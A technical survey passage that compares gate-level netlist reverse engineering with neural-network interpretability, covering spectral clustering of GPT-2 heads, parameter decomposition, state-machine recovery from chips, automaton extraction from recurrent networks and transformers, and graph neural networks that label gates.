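| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −1 | −1 |

The sign separates the triangles, and the smaller values mark the two nodes at the boundary. To find *k* groups, the method takes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each node *k* coordinates. It then runs k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into *k* compact clusters.

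### Why this finds cores better than words

Hardware researchers have mostly used these methods to separate a chip's functional cores. According to Karadağ and colleagues, Couch and colleagues (2016) used an approximation of the n-cut. Cakir and Malik (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Digital ICs through Geometric Embedding of Circuit Graphs*, used eigenvectors of the graph to turn each gate into a point, then clustered the points. Their follow-up, *Revealing cluster hierarchy in gate-level ICs using block diagrams* (2019), also takes a block diagram of the chip, with the blocks' relative sizes, and matches the clusters to it. Werner and colleagues (2018) refined their clusters with other structural properties and had a person inspect a drawing of the netlist. These additions suggest that density alone was not enough to separate the cores.

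Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018), in *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, criticise Couch and colleagues for not thoroughly examining clusters that mixed pieces of different designs. These clusters could mean either that the designs shared a component or that the method had made a mistake. The method could also mislabel a structure missing from the netlists it learned from, especially if there were few of them. This is a serious weakness in a search for Trojans, because a Trojan may be new.

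Meade and colleagues were themselves trying to recover words, and did not test the n-cut for that purpose. The 2-bit adder shows why it would do badly. Draw an edge from each wire's source to every gate or flip-flop that reads it, and include the four inputs as nodes. The low column then consists of the inputs `w4` and `w2`, the gates `w5` and `w7`, and the flip-flop `w12`. Only the carry leaves it, along two edges, so separating this column from the rest gives

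$$\frac{2}{12} + \frac{2}{22} \approx 0.26.$$

Separating the three-bit register from the rest gives

$$\frac{3}{3} + \frac{3}{31} \approx 1.10,$$

because the bits of a register have no wires to each other. The n-cut thus prefers a division that splits all three words. In a 32-bit adder of this design, the cheapest cut between columns would be near the middle, with half of each word on either side.

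Engineers who lay out chips also partition netlists, but Meade and colleagues warn against confusing that task with reverse engineering. Layout engineers want a low cut, meaning few wires between the parts. Reverse engineers are looking for the designer's module boundaries, and a low cut is only a clue to where those are.

Another structural method groups gates that can all reach one another through feedback loops. Meade and colleagues point out that it cannot divide a netlist without such loops, such as the encryption core with 6,720 flip-flops in their tests. One pass through a transformer has no loops either, so this method would put every neuron in its own group.

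### Clusters in small image networks

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied spectral clustering to the weights of trained networks. They made each neuron a node and drew edges between neurons in adjacent layers, weighted by the absolute size of the connection. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes were channels, each of which holds one filter's output across the image. They used 12 clusters for their main results. When they repeated some experiments with other numbers of clusters, the results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 but not with 2.

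An n-cut with 12 groups can range from 0 to 12. If the groups were equal in size and the connections evenly spread, 11/12 of each group's connections would leave it and the n-cut would be 11. Networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so they had almost no clusters.

A few large weights among many small ones can lower the n-cut wherever they are, so a drop during training does not by itself show that a network has become organised into modules. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. If the trained network had a lower n-cut than the shuffled ones, the arrangement of its weights must have contributed to the low value.

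They trained these networks on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and items of clothing. Almost all were more clusterable after training than before, but how they compared with versions whose weights had been shuffled depended on the training method. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the n-cut both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffled versions. Pruning, which here removed 90% of the weights, also lowered the n-cut in absolute terms, but in small convolutional networks it did not lower it relative to the shuffled versions. A larger convolutional network, trained on colour photographs, was generally more clusterable than its shuffled versions only when the researchers combined pruning with dropout.

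The clearest result came from six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All six were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Inception-V3 had the strongest clusters in absolute terms, but its architecture has parallel branches, so its designers probably supplied much of that structure.

The n-cut uses only the weights, so it can't show that a cluster performs a function. Filan and colleagues tested the link to function indirectly, using images with two digits side by side. In one task, the digits were identical and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to add them modulo 10, which should favor processing each half separately. As predicted, networks trained on addition were more clusterable than those trained on naming when measured relative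 to their shuffled versions, but not in absolute terms. Filan and colleagues also tried training networks to be clusterable, which the section on hierarchy covers.

In the experiments, some networks had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Such a score is misleading because it depends little on most of the neurons, so Filan and colleagues retrained those networks. A small, isolated test circuit would cause the same problem in a netlist.

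### A map of GPT-2 from its weights

In the networks that Filan and colleagues clustered as layered graphs, a neuron connects only to adjacent layers. The residual stream of a transformer lets every component reach every later one, so an analyst has to decide which of these possible connections count. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does this by measuring how closely the directions one component writes to match the directions another reads from. If the matrix W describes the writing and R the reading, their coupling is

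$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert},$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the size of the product $u_i \cdot r_j$ from the earlier discussion of private wires, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. If the directions were random, C² would average one divided by the width of the stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small.

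Training moves the couplings far from chance. Wang measured three couplings for each pair of attention heads, because the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values. Among key couplings in GPT-2 small, 55% were well above chance and 34% well below it. Before training, about 2% were on either side. A coupling well below chance is the closest thing in this map to a missing wire, since the earlier head's output has little effect on the later head. In training checkpoints of Pythia-160m, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps and weak ones later.

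The neuron graph is also less uniform than the number of possible pairs suggests. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. If the neurons' directions were random, about 14 pairs would have a coupling above 0.2, but Wang found 140,927. That is still only about one pair in 4,400, so a clustering algorithm would have gaps to find if it could ignore the weak couplings. It is doubtful that it can, because much of the model's ability to copy repeated text is spread over many connections. The 100 neurons with the strongest couplings into the model's induction heads accounted for less than 1% of that ability, and the top 1,000 for 19.5%.

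Wang had to choose a threshold for counting couplings between heads as edges, because nearly half were well above chance and including all of those would have made the graph very dense. Wang kept only the 1,051 of 28,512 couplings that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers between the heads. Wang then divided the graph with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups as long as modularity rises, merges each group into one node, and repeats.

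The result was five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. Eleven heads were outside the main graph. The modularity is weak evidence on its own, because an algorithm that searches for groups will find some in a random graph too. For a random graph the size of Wang's, with 133 nodes and 717 links, a 2004 approximation by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral gives a highest expected modularity of about 0.27. Wang reports no comparison with a shuffled graph like the one Filan and colleagues made.

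Two results give better reason to think the communities are real. Ten runs from different random starting points gave similar partitions, nine of which had five communities. The five induction heads were also in the same community every time. If the 133 heads were assigned at random to groups of these sizes, all five would be in the same group about once in 440 tries.

Every community in GPT-2 spans at least eight of the twelve layers, whereas related gates on a chip usually sit close together. About 6% of head pairs in adjacent layers are linked, compared with 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. The residual stream lets heads connect to distant layers as easily as to adjacent ones.

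### Removing a community

Ablation, which disables part of a network and measures what changes, can test whether a group found by partitioning the weights is a module. Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can predict only the second block, by copying the first, so the difference in prediction error between the blocks measures copying. Wang then froze the output of chosen attention heads at its average. Each control is the median result for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set.

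| Heads frozen | Number | Copying lost | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Rest of their community | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The partition found 25 supporting heads that researchers would have missed by testing heads one at a time. The model loses more copying without these 25 than without the five induction heads. The two losses add up to more than 100%, so the two sets overlap in what they do. The contrast was greater in GPT-2 medium, where freezing the five main induction heads reduced copying by 4.7% and freezing their community of 47 heads reduced it by 93.4%.

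The evidence is weaker for some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of 1,024 heads, which is too large to be a useful module. Wang couldn't build controls with the same number of heads per layer without overlapping the community, and the overlapping controls destroyed 90.5% of copying. In GPT-Neo, random sets of heads did nearly as much damage as the community, and Wang does not count that model as evidence.

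Even for GPT-2 small, the test supports only one of the five communities. Wang did not remove the others, so they may have no distinct function, and removing one of them might damage copying just as badly. The copying community also does more than copying, since freezing it lowered the probability that the model gave to the correct next token in ordinary text by about 40% on average.

Ablation also shows only that a part is necessary. Cutting the clock wire in the 2-bit adder would stop the register from storing any sum, although the clock does no adding. In Wang's second experiment, deleting two directions from the residual stream destroyed 82–96% of copying in six models. In Pythia-6.9B these were 2 of 4,096 dimensions, but removing them also ruined the model's predictions on ordinary text. The two directions may carry something that most of the network needs, as a clock does, rather than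 belong to a copying module.

A hardware analyst can disable gates in a simulator in the same way, but needs to do so less often, because if a cluster on a chip looks like an adder, the analyst can check its exact logic to confirm the guess. Researchers have no library of exact functions to compare with a cluster of attention heads, so they must rely on ablation for much of the evidence that the cluster has a specific function.

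### Grouping neurons by when they are active

The couplings describe what a network's weights permit, but Wang notes that they don't show which connections the network uses on a given text. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead recorded how active each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models was on a varied set of texts. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and texts into groups at the same time, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of texts. It repeatedly moves one neuron or text to whichever group most improves a score that favours both this matching and groups of similar size.

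The modules matched recognisable subjects. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, one responded to programming. With twenty, the algorithm found narrower modules, including one for analysing and debugging code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of ten modules identified a text's category 75% of the time. Accuracy was 71% with groups from k-means and 61% with groups from spectral clustering of the same activity.

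Yu and colleagues did not disable any of the modules, so their results show which neurons respond to programming but not which ones the model needs to write a program. On a chip, a circuit that checks the adder for errors would switch whenever the adder did, so grouping gates by activity would put the two together. Wang cites a 2026 study by Xu that does test removal. It clusters attention heads by activity, then compares the effect of removing those clusters with the effect of removing random sets.

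Yu and colleagues also assign every neuron to exactly one module. They call this a simplification that identifies each neuron's main function, and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. Wang's partition likewise assigns each head to one community. Such a division fails if neurons or heads take part in several computations, as with features in superposition.

### Splitting the weights into a sum

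Parameter decomposition removes that restriction by dividing the weights instead of the neurons. Braun and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in the paper that also presented the disputed test model. They write a network's full list of weights θ as a sum of components,

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n,$$

where each component is as long as θ itself. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each must be simple, meaning that its matrices read from and write to few directions.

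The example of three features on two neurons shows the difference. A layer that writes three inputs along the three feature directions has a weight matrix that splits like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

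When only the second input is on, removing the first and third components leaves the output unchanged. The decomposition preserves all three features, although the second and third components use the same two neurons. Sorting the neurons into separate groups could not produce this decomposition. In other networks, two components can share a single weight, with 0.3 of it in one and 0.5 in the other.

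Braun and colleagues recovered components of this kind from small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The method was expensive, because every component is as large as the whole network, and its results depended heavily on the training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it cheaper later that year in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into pieces that read from one direction and write to one direction. A second network predicts, for each input, how important each piece is, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

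$$g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises changes in the network's output and also penalises high importance, so a piece can count as unimportant only if the network works without it.

This makes ablation part of the search, whereas Wang divides the network first and then tests one of the groups. Like any ablation, it covers only the inputs the researchers try. The pieces are also smaller than most mechanisms, so someone still has to sort them into modules according to which pieces the network needs together.

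## Recovering state machines from chips and automata from recurrent networks

Engineers usually design a chip's control logic as a finite-state machine. It has a finite set of states $S$, a set of inputs $I$, a start state $s_0$ and a transition function

$$\delta : S \times I \to S,$$

which gives the next state for each current state and input. An output function then produces the control signals. In a Moore machine the outputs depend only on the current state, while in a Mealy machine they also depend on the input.

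A chip keeps the current state in flip-flops and updates it once per clock cycle. A binary encoding needs three flip-flops for up to eight states. A one-hot encoding uses one flip-flop per state and sets only the current state's flip-flop to 1. To recover the state machine, an analyst has to find the flip-flops that hold the state and then list the transitions.

### A counter with a state it never enters

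This netlist is a counter that runs 00, 01, 10 and back to 00:

```
d0 = NOR(q1, q0)
q0 = FF(d0)
q1 = FF(q0)
```

With the state written as `q1` then `q0`, its complete transition table is:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 |
| 11 | 10 |

No row leads to 11, so a counter that starts at 00 never gets there. The designer probably never specified what should happen in 11, and the synthesis tool chose whatever saved gates. If a disturbance put the counter in 11, the counter would rejoin the cycle one clock tick later.

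Mistakes in the first step carry over to the second. If the analyst misses `q1`, the machine seems to have two states, where state 0 leads to either 0 or 1, and state 1 leads to 0. Each of these transitions does occur, but the analyst can no longer see that the machine counts to three. Including an unrelated data flip-flop doubles the number of possible states but doesn't hide anything.

### Finding the flip-flops that hold the state

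One clue is feedback. The next state depends on the current one, so signals from the state flip-flops must be able to return to them. In the counter, `q0` feeds `q1`, and `q1` feeds `q0` through the NOR gate, so they belong to one strongly connected component, a group in which every member can reach every other. The register in the 2-bit adder has no such loop.

Many data registers also have a feedback path, such as a register that keeps a running total and feeds its own adder. According to *ReIGNN* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2021), Shi and colleagues therefore discarded any candidate state register that did not affect a control signal, such as the select wire of a multiplexer or the enable wire of a register.

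Meade, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, used a clue that reverses the logic of word recovery. The bits of a data word tend to have similar fan-in, whereas each bit of a state usually depends on conditions of its own. Their tool, RELIC, first rewrites the netlist with only AND gates, OR gates and inverters. To compare two flip-flops, it scores each input of one against each input of the other, repeating the procedure on the gates behind them to a fixed depth. It then pairs up as many similar inputs as it can:

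$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of matched pairs}}{\text{larger number of inputs}}.$$

If one gate has four inputs and the other has three, and RELIC can match all three, the score is 0.75. RELIC classifies a flip-flop that resembles enough others as data and treats the rest as candidates for state flip-flops.

RELIC found all the control flip-flops in its four main test designs, with an overall accuracy between 79.6% and 100%. Accuracy was lowest on a serial interface, where it flagged about a third of the flip-flops as holding state when only a tenth did. The results also depend on thresholds the user must set. When Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues ran their own version with three settings from the literature, it found from 24% to 88% of the state flip-flops in one-hot designs.

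Their alternative, ReIGNN, needs no such thresholds. It trains a graph neural network to label each flip-flop from its own properties and those of nearby gates. One property is how central a gate is in the netlist, because control signals have to reach many parts of a chip. If a flip-flop labeled as state has no feedback loop, ReIGNN relabels it as data. It found 97.7% of state flip-flops on average, with a balanced accuracy of 96.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on state and data flip-flops, so the far more numerous data flip-flops don't dominate the score. In an encryption design with 2,994 flip-flops, 15 of which held state, ReIGNN missed at most one state flip-flop and mislabeled 9 to 11 data flip-flops as state.

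Its worst result was 74.6%, on another serial interface, because it labelled counters as state. A counter is a state machine, but Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues classify it as data unless it holds the state of the control logic. By that rule, the three-state counter above is control if it steps a chip through three phases of an operation and data if it counts incoming bytes.

Pan, Dong and colleagues (2025) report that RELIC-GNN, the newest of these tools, found every state flip-flop in 19 designs, with an average accuracy of 88.37%. Only 30.49% of the flip-flops it flagged held state. Accuracy is a poor measure here because state flip-flops are so rare. The largest design had 113,432 flip-flops, 10 of them for state. RELIC-GNN flagged about 1,700 in that design, yet its accuracy was 98.47%. A program that labelled every flip-flop there as data would have been 99.99% accurate without finding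 any state flip-flops.

Pan and colleagues also report that RELIC-GNN beats ReIGNN, but they compared it with their own version of ReIGNN because they could not obtain the original code. On their encryption design, that version flagged about 500 flip-flops to find 14. The original made about 10 false identifications on a very similar design, so the comparison may depend as much on the implementation and the netlists as on the method.

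### Listing the transitions

The simplest way to list the transitions is to set the flip-flops to each state, try every input and simulate one clock cycle. With $s$ state flip-flops and $i$ inputs, this takes $2^{s+i}$ simulations. The counter has two flip-flops and no inputs, so it needs four. *Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT* (Geist, Meade and colleagues, 2023) extracts a state machine with 1,222 inputs from the small processor ibex. It has that many because it reads signals from all over the chip.

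A binary decision diagram can save some of this work. It represents a function as a branching series of tests on its inputs and merges identical branches. For `d0` in the counter, the diagram tests `q1` first. If `q1` is 1, `d0` is 0 and the program can ignore `q0`. Geist and colleagues note that this approach does not scale to larger machines or to counters with many bits.

*Netlist Reverse Engineering for High-Level Functionality Reconstruction* (Meade, Zhang and Jin, 2016) presents REFSM, a tool that also skips irrelevant inputs. For example, once one input of an AND gate is 0, the others no longer affect its output. REFSM still has to account for every combination of inputs, because it reports the conditions that cause each transition.

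Its successor, REFSM-SAT, gives up the conditions and lists only which states can follow which. It relies on a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true together. To find what follows state 01 in the counter, REFSM-SAT works as follows:

1. It gives the solver one statement for each gate, plus the statements that `q1` is 0 and `q0` is 1.
2. The solver returns a solution in which the next state is 10.
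3. REFSM-SAT adds the statement that the next state is not 10 and runs the solver again.
4. The solver finds no solution, so 10 is the only state that can follow 01.

REFSM-SAT then repeats this for state 10 and continues until it finds no new states. If the counter had an enable input that froze it when set to 0, the second run would return 01, and only the third would fail.

On ibex, REFSM took about 37 minutes and REFSM-SAT took 0.31 seconds. An average transition in that design has 5.59 million different conditions, and REFSM has to work through them all. On a larger processor, REFSM had not finished after four days, while REFSM-SAT took 0.79 seconds. REFSM-SAT was slower on one older benchmark, where it took 13.8 seconds and REFSM took 0.09. The two tools produced identical state graphs wherever both finished.

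Geist and colleagues also remove everything outside the fan-in cones of the state flip-flops before they start. They then treat every other flip-flop as an input that can take any value. A solver that covers all these values will find every real transition if the netlist is correct, but it may also report transitions that never happen. For example, if two data flip-flops are never both 1 on the real chip, the graph will still include any transition that requires both to be 1.

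### The iPhone's vibration controller

These methods need the state flip-flops to be separable from the rest of the chip. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) examines a commercial chip whose state flip-flops are not separable in this way, an FPGA in the iPhone 7 that Apple's firmware calls Maggie. It controls the Taptic Engine, the actuator that makes the phone's fixed home button feel as if it clicks. The researchers acted as a competitor trying to steal the chip's algorithm.

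The netlist was fairly easy to get because the bitstream was in Apple's public firmware, unencrypted, and an open-source project had already documented most of the format. The netlist had 5,046 elements, including 1,342 flip-flops and four units that multiply numbers and add up the products. Thirty-six wires had no known source or destination, and the researchers repaired them by hand as they learned what the surrounding circuitry did.

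The feedback test failed almost completely. It found 55 strongly connected components, but 48 had three gates or fewer and one had more than 5,000, so nearly the whole design was a single candidate for the state machine. Other published tools had no public code or could not read FPGA netlists. The state machines were so interwoven that the researchers often could not separate them by hand either. They settled for labelling a flip-flop as control if it fed a select or enable pin, then inspecting its neighbours. Karadağ and colleagues say that one of the field's overly idealised assumptions is that a state machine forms a small, separable component, because feedback in real designs often joins control and datapath.

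Word recovery went much better. Klix and colleagues found 35 arithmetic structures by following carry chains and checking each candidate with a solver. They gave DANA the registers they had already identified, so that control flip-flops would cause fewer errors, and used it to group the flip-flops into 118 registers. They grouped one-bit multiplexers by their select wires into 160 word-wide ones. Including the parts they identified by hand, such as the communication interfaces, they assigned 83% of the gates to a structure. They also propagated the bit order, so they could read the registers' contents as numbers.

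They still did not know when each part was active. To find out without untangling the control logic, they built a small circuit board that fits between Maggie and the phone, recorded the signals going in and out, and fed the recorded inputs to a simulator. The simulator computed the value of every control wire in every clock cycle.

The four multiplying units did nearly all the arithmetic, each repeating a fixed sequence of operations. For each operation, the researchers traced the operands backwards. At a multiplexer, they used the simulated select value to determine which input to follow. At a register, they looked up the cycle in which it had last stored a value and continued from there. They stopped when they reached a memory, an interface or another multiplying unit. They turned the resulting list of equations into a Python program, whose outputs matched the recorded ones.

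A signal-processing expert could then read the program without knowing anything about the netlist. It was a feedback controller that filtered the sensor signals, estimated how the actuator was moving and corrected the difference from the intended movement. It contained the exact filter coefficients that Apple had chosen.

The project took months, much of it spent writing tools. Klix and colleagues later automated the backward tracing by filling in the simulated control values and leaving the data as symbols, which cut weeks of work on Maggie to days. They also tested the improved methods on an open-source signal-processing design, so they could check the results against its documentation. An expert who did not know what the design was drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one.

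They still describe separating control logic as an unsolved problem. Their workaround needs a working device, and the equations cover only the behaviour that occurred during recording. If Maggie had a mode the phone never entered, the Python program would not include it. Researchers who study recurrent networks face the same limitation because they, too, usually learn transitions by watching the network run.

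### Dividing up a continuous state

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current symbol and $g$ is the function the network learned. For a yes-or-no task, another function labels each hidden state as accept or reject. This is a state machine, except that $h$ can take an enormous number of values. Researchers try to replace this machine with a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine in which each state either accepts or rejects.

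The analyst can skip the first hardware step, because the architecture shows which numbers hold the state. The feedback test would not have helped anyway, because every hidden unit can normally affect every other, so the network forms one large component, as Maggie did. The hard part is deciding which values of $h$ count as the same state, whereas on a chip two states are the same if their bits match.

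Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe Omlin and Giles's 1996 method for extracting an automaton from a recurrent network. The method divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into a grid of boxes. It starts in the box that contains the initial state, feeds in each possible symbol and records which box the network enters. It repeats this for every new box. Each visited box becomes a state of the automaton, and the first hidden state to reach the box determines all its transitions.

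This is the same outward search that REFSM-SAT performs from a chip's reset state, but here one sample stands for a whole region. Suppose a network is meant to count to three, and each symbol turns its hidden state by 120 degrees around a circle. Three 120-degree regions, each centred on one position, give a perfect three-state automaton. If training produced a turn of 119 degrees, the regions and sampled transitions would be the same, but the hidden state would fall behind by one degree per symbol and be in the wrong region after 61 symbols. A flip-flop does not drift, because it stores a clean 0 or 1 in every cycle. A trained network may also correct small errors, but the analyst has to check whether it does.

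The number of boxes in the grid also grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight hidden units, which give 256 boxes if each unit's range is split into two intervals. Fifty units give about $10^{15}$. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks with at least 50 units, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

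Other researchers used k-means to cluster the hidden states that a network reached on sample inputs. This avoids the huge grid, but the analyst has to choose the number of clusters beforehand. If two different states end up in the same cluster, the method has no way to separate them.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to avoid fixing the regions in advance. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the machine accepts a particular string. An equivalence query tests a proposed automaton and returns a string on which it is wrong, if there is one.

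Suppose a network accepts strings of 1s whose length is a multiple of three. L* keeps a table with a row for each string it has tried and a column for each possible continuation:

| String so far | Then nothing | Then one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |
| 111 | accept | reject |

Strings with identical rows lead to the same state. The first column alone doesn't distinguish the strings 1 and 11, but the second column does. The row for 111 is the same as the row for the empty string, so 111 leads back to the start. The result is the counter's three-state cycle. The counter's unreachable state 11 has no equivalent here, because no string leads to it.

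The researcher can answer a membership query by running the network, but equivalence queries are harder because nobody can test every string. Weiss and colleagues look for counterexamples by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. The program explores the automaton from L* alongside the automaton defined by the regions. If the two classify a string differently, it runs the network on that string. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

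On seven standard test languages, this method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. On networks trained on random languages, it recovered the exact target in 36 of 54 cases. It also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the method soon found that the network accepted "25.net". The method could not find an accurate automaton for this network. After 178 seconds, L* generated a candidate with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings.

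Each counterexample is a string on which the network differs from the proposed automaton. Every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's behaviour, so the automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour. But the search for counterexamples can end while the automaton and the network still differ, and Weiss and colleagues leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work.

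### Transformers and state-space models

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol, because it can look back at the entire input. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) build an intermediate model with a continuous state to imitate the transformer, then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to that model. They describe the resulting state transitions as a simulation of how the transformer works, not a true picture of it.

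In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue that the intermediate model is unnecessary. They treat the activations just before the output as the state and divide up the activation space directly. They also extend L* from accept-or-reject automata to Moore machines. Their transformers had one layer and a residual stream 16 numbers wide, and each learned one of seven simple languages. For five of the languages, the method recovered the target machine in all three runs.

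Their results for the parity language show how the method can fail. A parity machine has two states and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The transformers learned this only for short strings, and on average made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. The method still returned the exact parity machine in two of three runs. At the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The search had stopped before reaching strings long enough to expose the difference.

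Extraction was more useful in another experiment, in which Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, as some earlier studies had done. For three languages, the extracted machines lacked a "garbage" state, which a string enters once no further symbols can make it valid. Valid strings never pass through that state, so the transformers had not learned it. A common accuracy measure can miss the problem because it excludes everything after a string's first invalid symbol.

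State-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, bring back an explicit state. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) gives the basic form:

$$h_k = A h_{k-1} + B x_k, \qquad y_k = C h_k,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices that the model learns. An analyst could divide up the values of $h_k$ as in any recurrent network. The update is linear in $h$, however, so nothing in it rounds the state to a fixed set of values. An error in $h$ fades only as fast as stored information in the same direction. A model that remembers something for thousands of steps will also carry small errors for thousands of steps, unless another part of the model corrects them.

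### How close the match is

| | State machine in a netlist | Automaton from a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Where the state is | Among thousands of unlabelled flip-flops | In a labelled vector |
| Possible states | A finite number of exact bit patterns | Regions that the analyst has to define |
| How the analyst finds transitions | A solver covers every input | The network runs on selected strings |
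| Typical error | Transitions that never occur on the real chip | Differences between states that the search missed |

Of the tasks compared so far, recovering a state machine is the most similar across the two fields, because a finite-state machine is the same mathematical object in a chip and in a network. Modules and features, by contrast, have to be redefined for networks. Software decompilation is a weaker comparison here because a compiled program's jumps and calls already show its control flow.

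The task is similar in both fields, but the methods are less alike. Exploring outwards from a start state works in both. In hardware, though, most of the effort goes into finding the flip-flops that hold the state, a problem that recurrent networks do not have. L* came from learning theory and needs only answers to queries about a machine's behaviour, so its success with recurrent networks is not evidence that they resemble netlists.

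The different errors in the last row of the table also matter for security. Suppose a machine misbehaves only after one sequence of 40 zeros and ones. In a netlist, the states that track this sequence appear in the state graph if the analyst has found the right flip-flops. Someone who can only run the machine on test strings would have about $10^{12}$ sequences of that length to try. Dividing up a network's hidden states might reveal this sequence sooner, but only if the search happened to detect that the hidden state changes as the sequence builds up.

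Query learning would also be hard to apply to current language models. The L* table needs a row for each combination of state and symbol. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a ten-state machine would require a million rows, and a model that tracks the content of a long document has far more than ten states.

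## Graph neural networks that label gates

Most of the algorithms described so far follow hand-written rules. ReIGNN and RELIC-GNN, which identify state flip-flops, instead learn from netlists where those flip-flops are already labeled. The same technique can label every gate in a netlist with the type of module it belongs to, such as adder, multiplier or control logic.

### Message passing on the 2-bit adder

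A graph neural network works on nodes and the edges between them. Each gate is a node that starts with a vector describing it. In each round of message passing, every gate averages its neighbours' vectors and combines the result with its own.

Suppose that a vector records only the gate's type, and that a gate's new vector is half its own plus half its neighbours' average. The three AND gates in the 2-bit adder start with identical vectors:

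| Gate | Neighbours | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `w5` | `w8`, `w10` | 0.75 AND, 0.25 XOR | 0.58 AND, 0.33 XOR, 0.04 OR, 0.04 flip-flop |
| `w9` | `w11` | 0.50 AND, 0.50 OR | 0.42 AND, 0.50 OR, 0.08 flip-flop |
| `w10` | `w5`, `w6`, `w11` | 0.67 AND, 0.17 XOR, 0.17 OR | 0.56 AND, 0.25 XOR, 0.17 OR, 0.03 flip-flop |

One round is enough to distinguish the three gates. After two rounds, their vectors also reflect the flip-flops two steps away.

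In practice the network learns how to combine the vectors. In one common version, the new vector of gate $v$ is

$$h_v' = \max\left(0,\; \left[\,W \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{u}(h_u),\;\; B\,h_v\,\right]\right),$$

where $u$ ranges over the neighbours of $v$, the square brackets join two vectors end to end, and training sets the matrices $W$ and $B$. A final layer turns each gate's last vector into a probability for every class. Training adjusts all these numbers until the predicted classes match the known labels.

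*GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach to labelling the gates of digital circuits. Besides the gate's own type, each starting vector includes counts of each gate type up to two steps away, the gate's input and output wires, and its connections to the chip's inputs and outputs. The gates within two steps of `w10` are two other ANDs, two XORs, an OR and a flip-flop. The final version of GNN-RE also replaces the plain average with attention, so it learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

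Chip inputs are not nodes in this graph, so the low sum gate `w7` has no neighbour except its flip-flop. It receives no messages from the rest of the adder, however many rounds the network runs. The network has to classify it from its starting vector.

### How well GNN-RE works

Alrahis and colleagues generated 37 designs from adders, subtractors, multipliers, comparators and control logic, with 104,727 gates in total. In some designs two adders feed a multiplier, and in others a comparator selects which operation reaches the output. After training on most of the designs, GNN-RE labelled 98.87% of the gates in the test designs correctly. The paper's headline figure of 98.82% is an average over nine test sets, most of them drawn from these same designs. That average excludes a small set of counters, shift registers and state machines, on which accuracy was 88%.

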